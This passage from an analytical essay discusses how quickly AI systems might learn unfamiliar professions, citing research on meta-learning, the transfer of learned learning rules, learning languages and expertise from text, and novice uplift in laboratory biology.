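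*Superintelligence 5* gives a simpler example of the same limit. Someone who thinks ten times as fast could find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that, for this reason, making researchers think faster should still help when adding more no longer does. It would make sense to run copies faster for a skill that needs many short rounds, and to run more of them if the rounds are few and long.

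The economist Phil Trammell examines these limits for scientific research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, try them and test the results, probably several times over. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as an accurate simulator of the factory. The parallelization technology available at any given time limits how many researchers are worth having, and standard models of AI progress leave out this limit.

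Trammell identifies two separate problems. Some steps must wait for the results of earlier ones, as in the medical example. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine what they find. He expects AI copies to coordinate much better than people, because they can start from identical weights and share code and experiment records without years of training. He thinks this would be a large but one-time improvement. After that, progress could still depend on how quickly people or AIs found better ways to coordinate more copies.

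His argument is about discovery, and learning a trade is in some respects easier to divide among copies. Two researchers who make the same discovery have wasted half their effort, but a trainee learns something even from a case that resembles thousands before it. Some tacit knowledge also needs to be discovered only once. If one copy found that a TEA laser works with roughly filed electrodes, it could tell all the others immediately.

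A pattern learned from thousands of cases is harder to pass on, especially if no copy can put it into words. Developers could collect records of what all the copies did, train one set of weights on them, and give every copy the new weights. People have no equivalent, since one surgeon's practice does not improve another's skill. *AI 2027* assumes that AIs will eventually solve this problem. *When Decades Become Days*, an essay about the scenario, quotes its description of 400,000 copies "linked by a global memory bank". Without some way to pool what they learn, each of k copies would still be a beginner who had seen only a few cases.

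Copies may also be too similar. Trammell notes that instances of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A hundred identical trainees might likewise overlook the same symptom in a hundred patients. Trammell thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. To measure the limits on parallel work, he proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. A similar test could use an unfamiliar practical skill.

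### Can the AI use the time well?

Speed and copies multiply whatever ability to learn the AI already has. For example, in a thought experiment from an online debate about how suddenly AI might improve, someone copies the mind of a 12-year-old many times into a virtual world. The copies have 1,000 years of subjective time, without aging, to study the entire internet and learn enough to produce new ideas that are useful to the world. Those 1,000 years would take ten calendar years at s = 100 and about five weeks at Bostrom's 10,000.

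The person who proposed it guessed that the 12-year-olds would probably fail. Copies of the same person at 19 would quite likely fail too, but they might succeed spectacularly. The older copies would be better at telling good sources from bad, dividing up the work sensibly and changing their plans as they learned more. The author thought there might be a fairly sharp threshold between the two ages, but wasn't sure.

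Nobody can run the experiment, and the guesses about its outcome are only intuitions. But it does draw attention to the learner's skill at learning, which the formula includes in r without showing it separately. A learner who cannot tell which cases are instructive, or who keeps studying in a way that does not work, could need a hundred times as many cases as a good one, and a high speed factor would mostly speed up unproductive study. Whether an AI could master an unfamiliar field in weeks therefore depends on how well it learns things unlike anything it has learned before.

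## How does a system learn to learn, and does that ability carry over to new fields?

People who have learned several languages usually find the next one easier. Learning to learn, or meta-learning, means learning new tasks faster after having learned many others. It lowers r, but perhaps only for tasks that resemble the earlier ones.

### Harlow's monkeys

The psychologist Harry Harlow ran the classic experiment in 1949. A monkey saw two different objects, one of which covered food. It moved one, got the food if it had chosen correctly, and then chose again between the same two objects, which sometimes swapped places. After a few trials, the experimenter began a new problem with two new objects. Harlow's monkeys worked through 344 of these problems. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that on the first eight problems they chose correctly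 on the second trial only 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. On the last 112, they were right on the second trial more than 90% of the time.

No learner could do much better than that. Nothing about two new objects shows which one covers the food, so the first choice is always a guess, even for a learner that thinks a thousand times faster than a monkey. The result of that guess reveals which object covers the food. If the monkey finds food, it should choose the same object again, and if not, it should switch. Psychologists call this rule "win-stay, lose-shift". In information theory, a problem with two equally likely answers contains one bit of information, and the first trial supplies that bit.

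The monkeys needed the hundreds of earlier problems to unlearn other ways of choosing. An inexperienced monkey may prefer the left side or keep going back to an object it likes. If it finds food under the object on the left, it can't yet tell whether the object or the position mattered. Harlow found these habits in the monkeys' errors and thought the monkeys learned by gradually dropping them.

Harlow defined the ability narrowly, as "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters" (quoted in Thomas, 2012, *Learning set formation and conceptualization*). Later experiments suggest that he was right to limit it to frequently encountered situations. In one that Medin reviews, monkeys had 2,000 trials with only six problems, and then learned new problems no faster than untrained monkeys. In another, monkeys trained mostly on familiar pairs of objects did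 worse on new pairs than monkeys that had seen new pairs throughout. A little variety can be enough, though. Monkeys that practiced every pairing of just four objects, with the correct one often changing, immediately did very well on new objects.

The monkeys had more trouble with a different kind of problem, in which the objects stay the same but the food moves from one to the other. The win-stay, lose-shift strategy solves this too. Chimpanzees that had learned to handle these reversals went straight on to solve problems with new objects, but monkeys carried over only part of what they had learned. Medin suggested that monkeys may come to expect food from objects, and so attend to the objects and ignore things like position, without learning an abstract rule.

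Whether a trained monkey has learned how to learn or only what to expect, it should do well on more problems of the same kind. We can find out which it has learned only by giving it a new kind of problem. The same is true of an AI that learns quickly on tasks similar to its training tasks.

### Two loops

Computer scientists describe learning to learn as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learner practices a single task. The outer loop runs over many tasks and changes what the learner starts each new task with, so that it learns the next one better. For Harlow's monkeys, the inner loop was a few trials with one pair of objects, and the outer loop was the series of 344 problems.

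Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the mathematics in full. In a simplified form, the outer loop tries to find:

min over φ of E[ L_i(θ_i(φ)) ], for tasks i drawn from p

- φ is what the learner carries from one task to the next.
- θ_i(φ) is the learner after a small amount of practice on task i, having started from φ.
- L_i is its error on new examples from task i, which it did not practice on.
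- p is the collection of tasks used for training, and E is the average over them.

Hoppmann and Scholz use the example of telling animals apart in photographs. Eight pictures each of cats and horses are too few to train an ordinary network from scratch. But a system that has trained on many other pairs of animals can find the animal in the picture and compare ears and outlines, so eight of each may be enough.

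The formula averages only over tasks drawn from p. If those tasks all involve animal photographs, a φ that helps with X-rays scores no higher for it, and any ability to learn radiology would be accidental. The dispute over transfer is therefore largely about which tasks AI companies can put into p.

### What the outer loop can change

The simplest choice for φ is a set of starting weights. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, looks for weights that become good at a new task after only a few updates:

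1. Start from φ and pick a training task.
2. Make an ordinary training update on a few examples, θ_i = φ − α∇L_i(φ). Here ∇L_i is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step.
3. Measure the error of the updated weights on other examples from the same task.
4. After doing this for several tasks, shift φ in the direction that would have made the errors in step 3 smaller.

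A toy example is a network with a single weight, whose error is the squared distance between that weight and the best value for the task. If the best value is 2 for one training task and 6 for another, and an update halves the distance, MAML will produce a starting weight of 4. One update then moves the weight to 3 or 5 and reduces the error from 4 to 1. But if a new task's best value is 100, the same update moves the weight only to 52 and leaves an error of 2,304. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and a good starting point for them is much more than an average, but a few updates are still enough only when a good solution is close to the starting point.

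In recurrent meta-reinforcement learning, which dates from 2016, the network learns each task by updating its memory instead. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known version, RL². At each step, the network receives its current observation, its last action and the reward for that action, and it updates an internal memory that lasts through several attempts at the same task. The outer loop adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts, so it favors a network that uses early attempts to gather information if this improves later attempts enough.

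After this training, the network can learn each new task in its memory, without changing its weights. A network trained on Harlow's problems could store the win-stay, lose-shift strategy in its weights and use its memory to record that the blue cup was empty.

Language models do something similar when they learn in context, although their developers did not originally train them for it. The outer loop is training to predict the next word across an enormous variety of documents. Many documents establish a pattern early, such as the format of a table or the meaning of an invented word, and a model that picks it up predicts the rest better. The text of the current session serves as the memory.

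Yao, Jia and colleagues (*Context-Adaptive Inference*, 2026) treat meta-learning and in-context learning as versions of one scheme, in which a system uses its context c to produce adapted settings θ(c), then predicts with them. They prove that adapting the settings explicitly and adapting through context amount to the same calculation, but only for a simple type of model that is very different from a chatbot. Hoppmann and Scholz warn that it is still hard to judge how much of what large models do is genuine meta-learning.

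Training on next-word prediction does not make a model particularly good at learning by trial and error. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained language models to do it. A model played the same game three times in a row, with a record of its earlier attempts in its context, and its reward was the number of attempts that succeeded. The training games were rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They then tested the models, without changing their weights, on solving a maze and on Mastermind, where the player works out a hidden sequence.

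They define how well a model learns by its regret, the gap between its total score and the score of a perfect player:

regret = N × J* − (G₁ + … + G_N)

N is the number of attempts, J* is the best possible average score per attempt, and G₁ to G_N are the model's scores. If a perfect player would always win, a model that fails once and then wins twice has a regret of 1.

Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, did about as well on the two new games as GPT-5.2, a much stronger model that had not received this training. It also did much better than models trained on the same games with ordinary reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that developers can train a model to learn better, and that the improvement carries over to some games it has never played. However, the new games were not very different from the training games. Mastermind closely resembles Wordle, since both involve guessing a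 hidden sequence and getting feedback on each guess. The maze is a better test, but it is still a short text puzzle with a clear goal.

### The Adaptive Agent and its successors

The best-known demonstration of fast learning by a meta-trained system is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The agent used the memory-based approach at a much larger scale, and its memory was a transformer, the type of network that language models use. It practiced a huge variety of generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, while an automatic curriculum kept choosing tasks at the edge of its ability. The researchers then fixed its weights and gave it new tasks. It experimented, worked out how each task operated and improved within minutes, about as quickly as human players did on the same tasks.

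The agent had already practiced an enormous number of tasks in the same world, with the same physics and controls, when it was compared with human players, who relied on a lifetime of experience elsewhere. The comparison therefore shows that r can be about 1 within one large family of tasks after a great deal of practice on that family, but not how the agent would do in a different kind of world.

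Researchers have since tried wider collections of tasks. *Vintix II* (2026) notes that earlier agents of its type learned well in context on their training tasks but had limited success on unseen ones. The new agent trained on 209 control tasks from ten domains, with another 46 held back for testing, and did substantially better than its predecessors on unseen tasks.

Another approach trains a network on records of other learners improving, so that it can improve in the same way on a new task. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) addresses the problem that these records get very long. Its system repeatedly compresses older experience into a memory of fixed size, and generally does as well as the original method with a much shorter context. An AI that had to learn a profession in context would need something like this, because years of cases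 would not fit otherwise.

Language models also learn from repeated work in the same environment. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) gave a model 109 tasks from four environments, including software repositories and databases, and let it learn only from its own attempts and the environment's feedback. Keeping useful experience in its context raised its average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. This resembles the tacit knowledge a new employee picks up in the first few weeks, such as how the local database is organized and which commands fail. However, the model could already program.

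Robots have gained less so far. *VLRLA* (2026) reports that a robot model that adapts in context succeeded in 60.6% of attempts at unseen simulated tasks, compared with 53.3% for a standard model. A system that used reinforcement learning without adapting in context reached 60.8%, so the improvement did not require in-context adaptation.

### Do learning methods transfer better than skills?

These systems can learn new tasks quickly when the tasks resemble their training. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that future systems will also learn very different tasks quickly. He supposes that AI takes over AI research and invents a much more sample-efficient way of learning, entirely inside a data center. A skeptic might expect that method to fail in hospitals and factories, since neural networks often transfer badly. Davidson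 replies that the skeptic is confusing a trained network with the method that trained it, and gives several examples:

- A network trained to play chess cannot play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same learning method to master both.
- A transformer trained on text cannot label images, but engineers have found that the transformer design also works for images, sound and robot control.
- A physicist cannot easily switch to practicing medicine, but the human brain can learn either subject. Evolution shaped it for life on the savanna, and people now use it to learn string theory.

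He adds that AI companies will be in a better position than evolution, which did not select for ability in physics. They can develop a learning method on some digital tasks, test it on others and on a few real-world ones, and keep changing it until it transfers. For example, they could check whether a method developed on coding and mathematics also works for learning World of Warcraft, specialized accounting software and government computer systems. If it does, he expects it to cope with work in the physical world too.

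The distinction between skills and methods seems right, and it removes a common objection. It is less clear how much the examples prove. AlphaZero's method needs exact rules, a definite winner and the ability to play against itself any number of times. Chess and Go meet these conditions, but nursing doesn't. The transformer spread to many fields, but people had to supply suitable data and work out how to use it in each one. Its success shows that one design can learn many things, but doesn't show that it can learn them all from a few cases.

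The brain is the best example of an ability to learn that carries over to new fields, because it learns distant fields from limited experience. But people created these fields and their training programs, so they ended up with ones that people can learn. An AI method would not necessarily share whatever built-in assumptions make medicine learnable for a human.

Tom Reed raised a different objection in May 2026, four months before Davidson's essay. He asks how anyone could design an excellent learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on. Evolution had such problems, but researchers confined to a data center would have only tests, which can mislead them. Reed points out that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a programming test. He thinks graders will do even worse on tasks that the researchers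 do not understand.

Reed also doubts that current training produces general ability. AI companies pay for practice environments, each of which takes an engineer about a week to build and addresses one observed failure. They would have less reason to keep doing this if training in a few fields made models good learners in every field. This is fair evidence that today's networks generalize poorly, but Davidson already agrees that they do. He even expects AI to still be worse than people at learning from little data when it first matches them at AI research.

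Davidson and Reed both want a learning method tested on varied problems, but they disagree about how well digital tasks can stand in for the rest. Davidson thinks digital work is already varied enough, with a few real tasks as a check, and that AI will be able to create more variety. Reed thinks the important problems cannot be found inside a data center. Digital tasks can differ as much as programming and accounting do, yet all give quick feedback and have success criteria that a program can check. A method could pass every test of that kind and still do badly in a field where results take months and people disagree about what went well.

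### A learning rule that a machine discovered

The most direct evidence on whether learning methods transfer comes from a method that researchers trained instead of designing by hand. Every reinforcement learning system has an update rule, which determines how the results of an action change the network. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's summary of the team's paper in *Nature*, describes how the researchers made this rule a neural network and trained it. Many agents, each playing its own game, learned using the same rule. At first the rule was random, and the agents learned nothing useful from it. The researchers repeatedly measured how well the agents did and adjusted the rule so that agents using it would do better.

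The researchers then gave the finished rule to new agents with no experience, in games it had not been trained on, so only the way of learning could carry over. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games performed well on two other collections of games, one with randomly generated levels and one set in three-dimensional spaces. The researchers added those collections to the training set to produce a second rule, then tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Across these tests, the discovered rules beat or roughly matched the best human-designed rules. They also worked in agents much larger than those used to discover them.

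This supports Davidson, because the new games looked very different and required different actions. It also supports Reed's point about variety, because the rule improved as the researchers used more environments and made them more diverse and complex. An earlier system, described in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), learned its rule from a small set of toy problems and could still train agents to play Atari games. But *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) reported that rules of this kind still did significantly worse in unseen environments, and explored better ways to choose the training tasks.

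All of these tests used games that an agent can restart at will. They show that a learning method can cope with new sights, actions and goals, but they reveal very little about fields where each case is expensive or feedback is slow. Even with a good learning rule, the agents needed a great deal of play to learn each new game. A method can therefore transfer well and still be too slow to master a profession in weeks.

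### Failures away from the training tasks

A small independent study gives a less favorable picture. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tried to discover a learning rule using 16 games that were themselves randomly generated neural networks. If this worked well, a developer could produce endless training tasks without any contact with the world. Gaspard compared the resulting rule with DeepMind's released one and with DQN, a standard learning method that people designed. On six games made by people, new agents reached these average scores after four million steps (higher is better):

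| Game | Untrained rule | Rule from random games | DeepMind's rule | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Practice on random games clearly improved the learning rule, which beat the untrained rule in every test. On four new random games, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, but it fell short of DQN on every game made by people. Gaspard suggests a plausible reason. The random games gave a reward at every step and always ended after 128 steps, so the rule had probably been trained on few problems in which good actions are rewarded only later. In Acrobot, by contrast, an agent has to swing a jointed arm back and forth to build momentum, and gets no benefit until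 it reaches the goal.

If that explanation is right, a learning method that develops on tasks with quick rewards could be weak in professions with slow feedback, where people find experience hardest to get. Developers could include tasks with delayed rewards, but they would first need to know that the delay mattered.

DeepMind's rule did worse than DQN on four of the six games and barely better than the untrained rule on Breakout. The last four games in the table are Atari games of the kind the rule had trained on. But Gaspard used much smaller agents that read the console's memory instead of the screen, and let them play for far less time than DeepMind did. Unsuitable settings may explain some of the difference, and so may the short training, since the rule's Qbert score was still rising. Still, the result shows that a rule can do badly after changes that a person would think minor, even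 when the game stays the same.

Results in robot control seem similar. Meta-World is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and one version of the test holds back whole families of tasks from training. The METTA system succeeded on just over 50% of attempts at these unseen families, which Najar and colleagues present as an improvement on earlier methods. It failed on the rest even though the arm and the simulator were familiar.

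Training in research skills seems to carry over somewhat better, at least between related fields. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, describes Faraday, a model that directs a coding agent and learned to reproduce results from machine-learning papers. It did better than two leading models on 73% of tasks like those it had trained on, and on 60% of tasks from scientific uses of AI that its developers had held back. However, all the tasks involved writing code and running experiments on a computer, so the two sets were more like each other than like work in a chemistry laboratory.

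Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* describes a larger source of such tasks, DiscoBench, which can generate more than 400 million AI research problems. Early results suggest that training on more varied problems improves performance on new ones. This is the sort of practice Davidson has in mind, but it covers only AI research, the field for which AI companies can most easily create tasks.

A more encouraging case is Dreamer, a reinforcement learning method. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) applied it to more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It beat specialized methods and learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. People designed Dreamer, so it isn't an example of a system learning to learn, but it does show how widely one method can work. They also note that adapting most reinforcement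 learning methods to a new domain takes substantial human expertise and experimentation. Davidson's examples are the methods that transferred well, and anyone who considers only those will be too optimistic about how well the next method will transfer.

### What people carry from one field to another

Psychologists have generally found that training in one skill does little to improve very different skills. Even a chess master's memory for positions hardly extends to random arrangements of the same pieces. On this evidence, Davidson's physicist would have to start nearly from the beginning in medicine.

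This fits his claim that methods transfer and skills don't, since the physicist could still become a doctor. But it also suggests that mastering one profession doesn't make an adult dramatically faster at learning another. A physicist who retrains as a surgeon may skip some of the science, but still has to practice on many operations. Schooling helps with nearly every profession because it teaches general tools such as reading and arithmetic, but a human-level AI would already have those.

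An AI could differ from people because its developers can change how it learns, which people can't do to themselves. But its record in programming and mathematics would be weak evidence about how many patients it would need to see. Forecasters should expect learning to learn to help a lot in fields close to the AI's training, but the benefit is much less certain in fields with slower feedback or less definite results. If the AI's learning method is as general as the brain's, the human precedent makes r = 1 a reasonable assumption for a distant field. That precedent doesn't support an r far below 1, so assuming one would require other evidence.

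### Measuring adaptability

Ordinary AI benchmarks mostly measure what a system can already do, so they do not settle this question. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, propose instead measuring how quickly a system learns new tasks. They think the field should give up artificial general intelligence as a goal and aim for systems that can learn to outperform people at anything people do, and at other useful tasks.

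Their case rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. A method does well when its assumptions suit the problems it is used on. They argue that people are specialists too, and seem general only because they don't notice what they cannot learn. Even Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess compared with computers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that the brain is extremely general, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable.

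The theorem is not much of an obstacle to a fast-learning AI, because the AI would only have to learn the fields that people work in. Those are a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and the brain shows that one learning method can handle them. The theorem is still a reason to doubt that a method tuned on software will work equally well in every other field, because the method's assumptions might be wrong there.

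Measuring adaptability would be more informative than another test of existing skill. But the speed of learning depends on thinking speed and the number of copies as well as on r, so a useful test would count the practice cases an AI needs to reach a professional standard and compare that with the number a person needs. The test would use fields that the AI's developers did not know about in advance.

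## How much of an expert's skill can be learned from text?

People who change professions usually start by reading, and an AI would too. Reading involves no waiting, so a fast AI could get through a field's literature in hours or days. Today's models have already trained on much of what people have published. Whatever an AI learns this way reduces the number of practice cases it still needs, by an amount that depends on what the texts contain.

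### Descriptions, records and the task itself

Text can hold three different things about a skilled task:

- Descriptions of the task, such as textbooks, manuals and advice.
- Records of people doing it, such as the moves of a chess game or the transcript of a negotiation.
- The task itself. A computer program or a mathematical proof is the finished work, so a reader sees exactly what the expert produced.

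Even a finished proof leaves something out, because mathematicians rarely publish the failed attempts that came before it.

Reed argues that for most work, the only data available are descriptions of it. Learning a job from them, he writes, is like trying to train AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. His example is the board game Dominion, which has plenty of strategy advice online. Anthropic's model Claude writes well about the game but, according to Reed, isn't great at playing it. He thinks this is because its training rewarded advice that looks good, whether or not it wins games. Programming is the main exception because code is the work itself, and he considers this one reason AI has progressed faster there than in other fields. He also concludes that better sample efficiency would not help much in those fields, because it is no use to a learner without relevant data.

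Many professions record at least part of their work in text, so "none at all" is too strong an answer for them. Lawyers draft contracts, doctors keep case notes and engineers write reports on accidents. Much of this material is private, but an AI company could buy access to it or get it from customers. The Dominion example is also only an impression, unsupported by win rates.

The opposing argument is that a model can infer patterns nobody stated if it sees enough examples. Hugh-Jones made this point about internet forums, whose readers pick up the culture without anyone explaining it. Next-word prediction encourages the same kind of learning. To predict how a forum's regulars will answer a newcomer's question, a model has to learn what annoys them, even if no post says so. Posts on a car repair forum describe repairs, but they also record people arguing, joking and giving advice. A model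 that reads them therefore gets much better evidence about how people discuss cars than about how a loose bolt feels. Hugh-Jones still thinks that text probably misses much of the tacit knowledge in most jobs.

### Learning a language from one book

Researchers have compared descriptions with records directly, using Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written texts. In the original experiment, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book and other reference material, then asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. A person who did not speak Kalamang took the same test with the same materials. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) recount in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* that the models did fairly well, but not as well as the person.

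The grammar book runs to 500 pages and contains both explanations of the grammar and more than 1,000 translated examples. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the two and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored its translations from 0 to 100 by how closely the letters and words matched a reference translation:

| Material given to the model | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
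|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| A separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |

The model translated into English as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book, but this gap fell to 0.7 when the researchers tidied up the examples and added word-by-word translations. A word list alone was more useful than 81,300 tokens of explanation. The researchers could predict the scores from how many of the test's words appeared in the material, so the explanations seem to have helped mainly by supplying extra vocabulary.

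The model learned vocabulary from the examples, and also something about word order that nobody had explained to it. In another test, it had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with the words out of order. It did at least as well with the examples alone as with the whole book, and better than with the explanations alone.

The comparison was somewhat biased against explanations, because the book was written for linguists, not for people learning to speak Kalamang. The translation test also had only 100 sentences, and no fluent speaker judged the results.

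Newer models can follow written rules if there are few enough of them. Petty and colleagues invented pairs of languages and gave GPT-5 the complete grammar and vocabulary, with no example sentences. With the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, its translations were almost always exactly right. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules a human language needs, and it did noticeably worse on sentences of more than 20 words. Changes in word order caused almost no trouble. The most common errors by models in the study were choosing the wrong word, making one up or leaving one untranslated, which suggests they had more difficulty finding the right entry in a long list than understanding the rules.

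These invented languages involved no tacit knowledge, since the rules covered everything. A profession's textbooks are much longer and still incomplete, so the result is only mildly encouraging for an AI that has to learn from them.

Developers can also train models to make better use of reference material. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) gave small models dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages, and rewarded them for good translations. The training excluded Kalamang and four other languages. One model's score for translating into Kalamang rose from 0.26 to 0.35 on a similar measure that runs from 0 to 1. Ordinary training on correct translations raised it only to 0.29 and made the model much worse at the other four new languages. This is a small example of learning to learn, but the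 grammar passages still contributed little. A model trained and tested without them scored 0.33, compared with 0.27 without example sentences and 0.26 without a dictionary.

The Kalamang results partly support both sides of the argument about text. The model learned more from records of the task than from descriptions several times as long, as Reed would expect. But about a thousand examples were enough for it to translate roughly, which suggests that even a modest collection of records could be valuable in a field that has mostly textbooks. Translation is an unusually favorable case, since both the task and the answer are text.

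### Learning a field by talking about it

The sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing gravitational-wave physicists in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he spent more time with them than with any other group. He acquired what he calls interactional expertise, the ability to understand a practice and discuss it competently without being able to do it. He calls the ability to do the work contributory expertise.

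Collins (2016) argues in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that interactional expertise is enough for many sound technical judgments. Managers of large scientific projects depend on it, and so do scientists who review papers about methods they have never used. He thinks working physicists need it too, because each practices only one or two specialties and learns about the others through conversation.

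Collins tested his own expertise twice (Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*). In the first test, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist in the field answered in writing. Nine more physicists then tried to identify Collins's answers. Seven could not tell, and the other two chose the physicist's.

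The second test, in 2015, had eight questions. One asked whether it would be possible to separate signals from two identical pairs of merging stars if they arrived a second apart. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers without knowing who had written them, giving each between one and four points:

| Who answered | Average score out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 |
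| Collins | 25 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 |

The best performer among the astronomers and astrophysicists told Collins that he had relied on seminars, papers he had read for committees, and articles at the level of *Scientific American*. Even with his scientific training and that much reading and listening, his answers were only slightly better than the social scientists'. But none of the group had tried to master the subject, and an AI would have read the entire literature. The test shows that years of conversation can be enough to answer such questions, but it doesn't show that conversation is necessary.

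Collins could not do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper. An AI might have less trouble with calculations, because textbooks and papers contain many worked examples, but it would have the same trouble as Collins with the apparatus.

Interactional expertise also goes out of date. Collins marked the other answers himself and thought the physicists had misunderstood the main reason for building a detector underground, but he was ten years behind. Physicists had once worried most about the gravitational effect of air moving in the wind, but had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Published papers reflected the change, so in this case an AI that kept up with the literature would have done better than Collins.

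Collins found it harder to keep track of whose opinions to take seriously. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field, published a paper linking his earlier results to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and discovered that nobody else had read it, because the physicists no longer trusted Weber. Almost 20 years later, the paper passed the automatic screening used by the main physics preprint server. Collins had a similar problem in September 2015, when physicists detected gravitational waves for the first time. He saved 104 emails from the first two days, written by 45 people, only 20 of whom he knew even slightly. He often could not tell how much weight to give what they wrote.

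### What people born blind know about color

In a study at Johns Hopkins University, blind adults knew that bananas are yellow, and they also understood that two bananas are likely to be the same color and why (National Eye Institute (2021)). Yazzolino, Aheimer and colleagues compared 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to test the philosopher John Locke's view that people born blind could memorize facts about color but never truly understand it. The blind participants could make similar inferences about objects they had never heard of. Emma Barratt, summarizing the research for the British Psychological Society, writes that they almost certainly got this knowledge from language.

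Blind people also know a good deal about how colors relate to each other. The *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words* describes similar results for visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". Blind and sighted adults give nearly identical answers when researchers ask them how similar such words are in meaning.

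Blind people's knowledge of color has gaps, though. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) cites an experiment in which blind people had much more difficulty than sighted people in sorting animals by color. One plausible reason is that speakers seldom mention what their listeners can see. If so, the information is easy to put into words but rarely appears in conversation, and an AI learning from text would have the same problem. Language also conveys weaker associations only partly. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also tended to think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people.

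Language models show similarly mixed results. According to *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), earlier research found that text-only models represent color words in a way that matches how people perceive the colors. But in *Does Visual Grounding*, models tested on sensory contrasts generally got only 50% to 70% right, including those also trained on images. Blind people are an imperfect comparison for a text-only model, because they can touch and hear the objects that others are talking about.

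An AI trained only on text might know which rashes are dangerous and why, but be unable to recognize one until it had also learned from photographs. A surgeon's sense of how hard to pull on tissue would be harder to teach it, because few people have recorded the forces involved.

### When the work requires hands

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much language models help beginners with practical scientific work. The researchers randomly gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models from mid-2025. Participants worked on a series of biology tasks in a laboratory for eight weeks, without human guidance.

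Only 5.2% of the people with language models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that having a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. The people with models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish.

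Models helped more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The contrast is consistent with written advice being less useful for hands-on work, although the two studies used different tasks and measures of success.

The laboratory trial is weaker evidence about what an AI could learn, because the learners were people, who had to know what to ask and could not always get accurate answers. An AI controlling its own instruments would not have to rely on a beginner to apply its knowledge. Today's models are also much stronger than those of mid-2025. But the result is a good reason not to treat a high score on written questions as evidence of practical skill. Both groups rated online video as their most helpful resource, which suggests they benefited from seeing someone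 do the work as well as reading about it.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down yet

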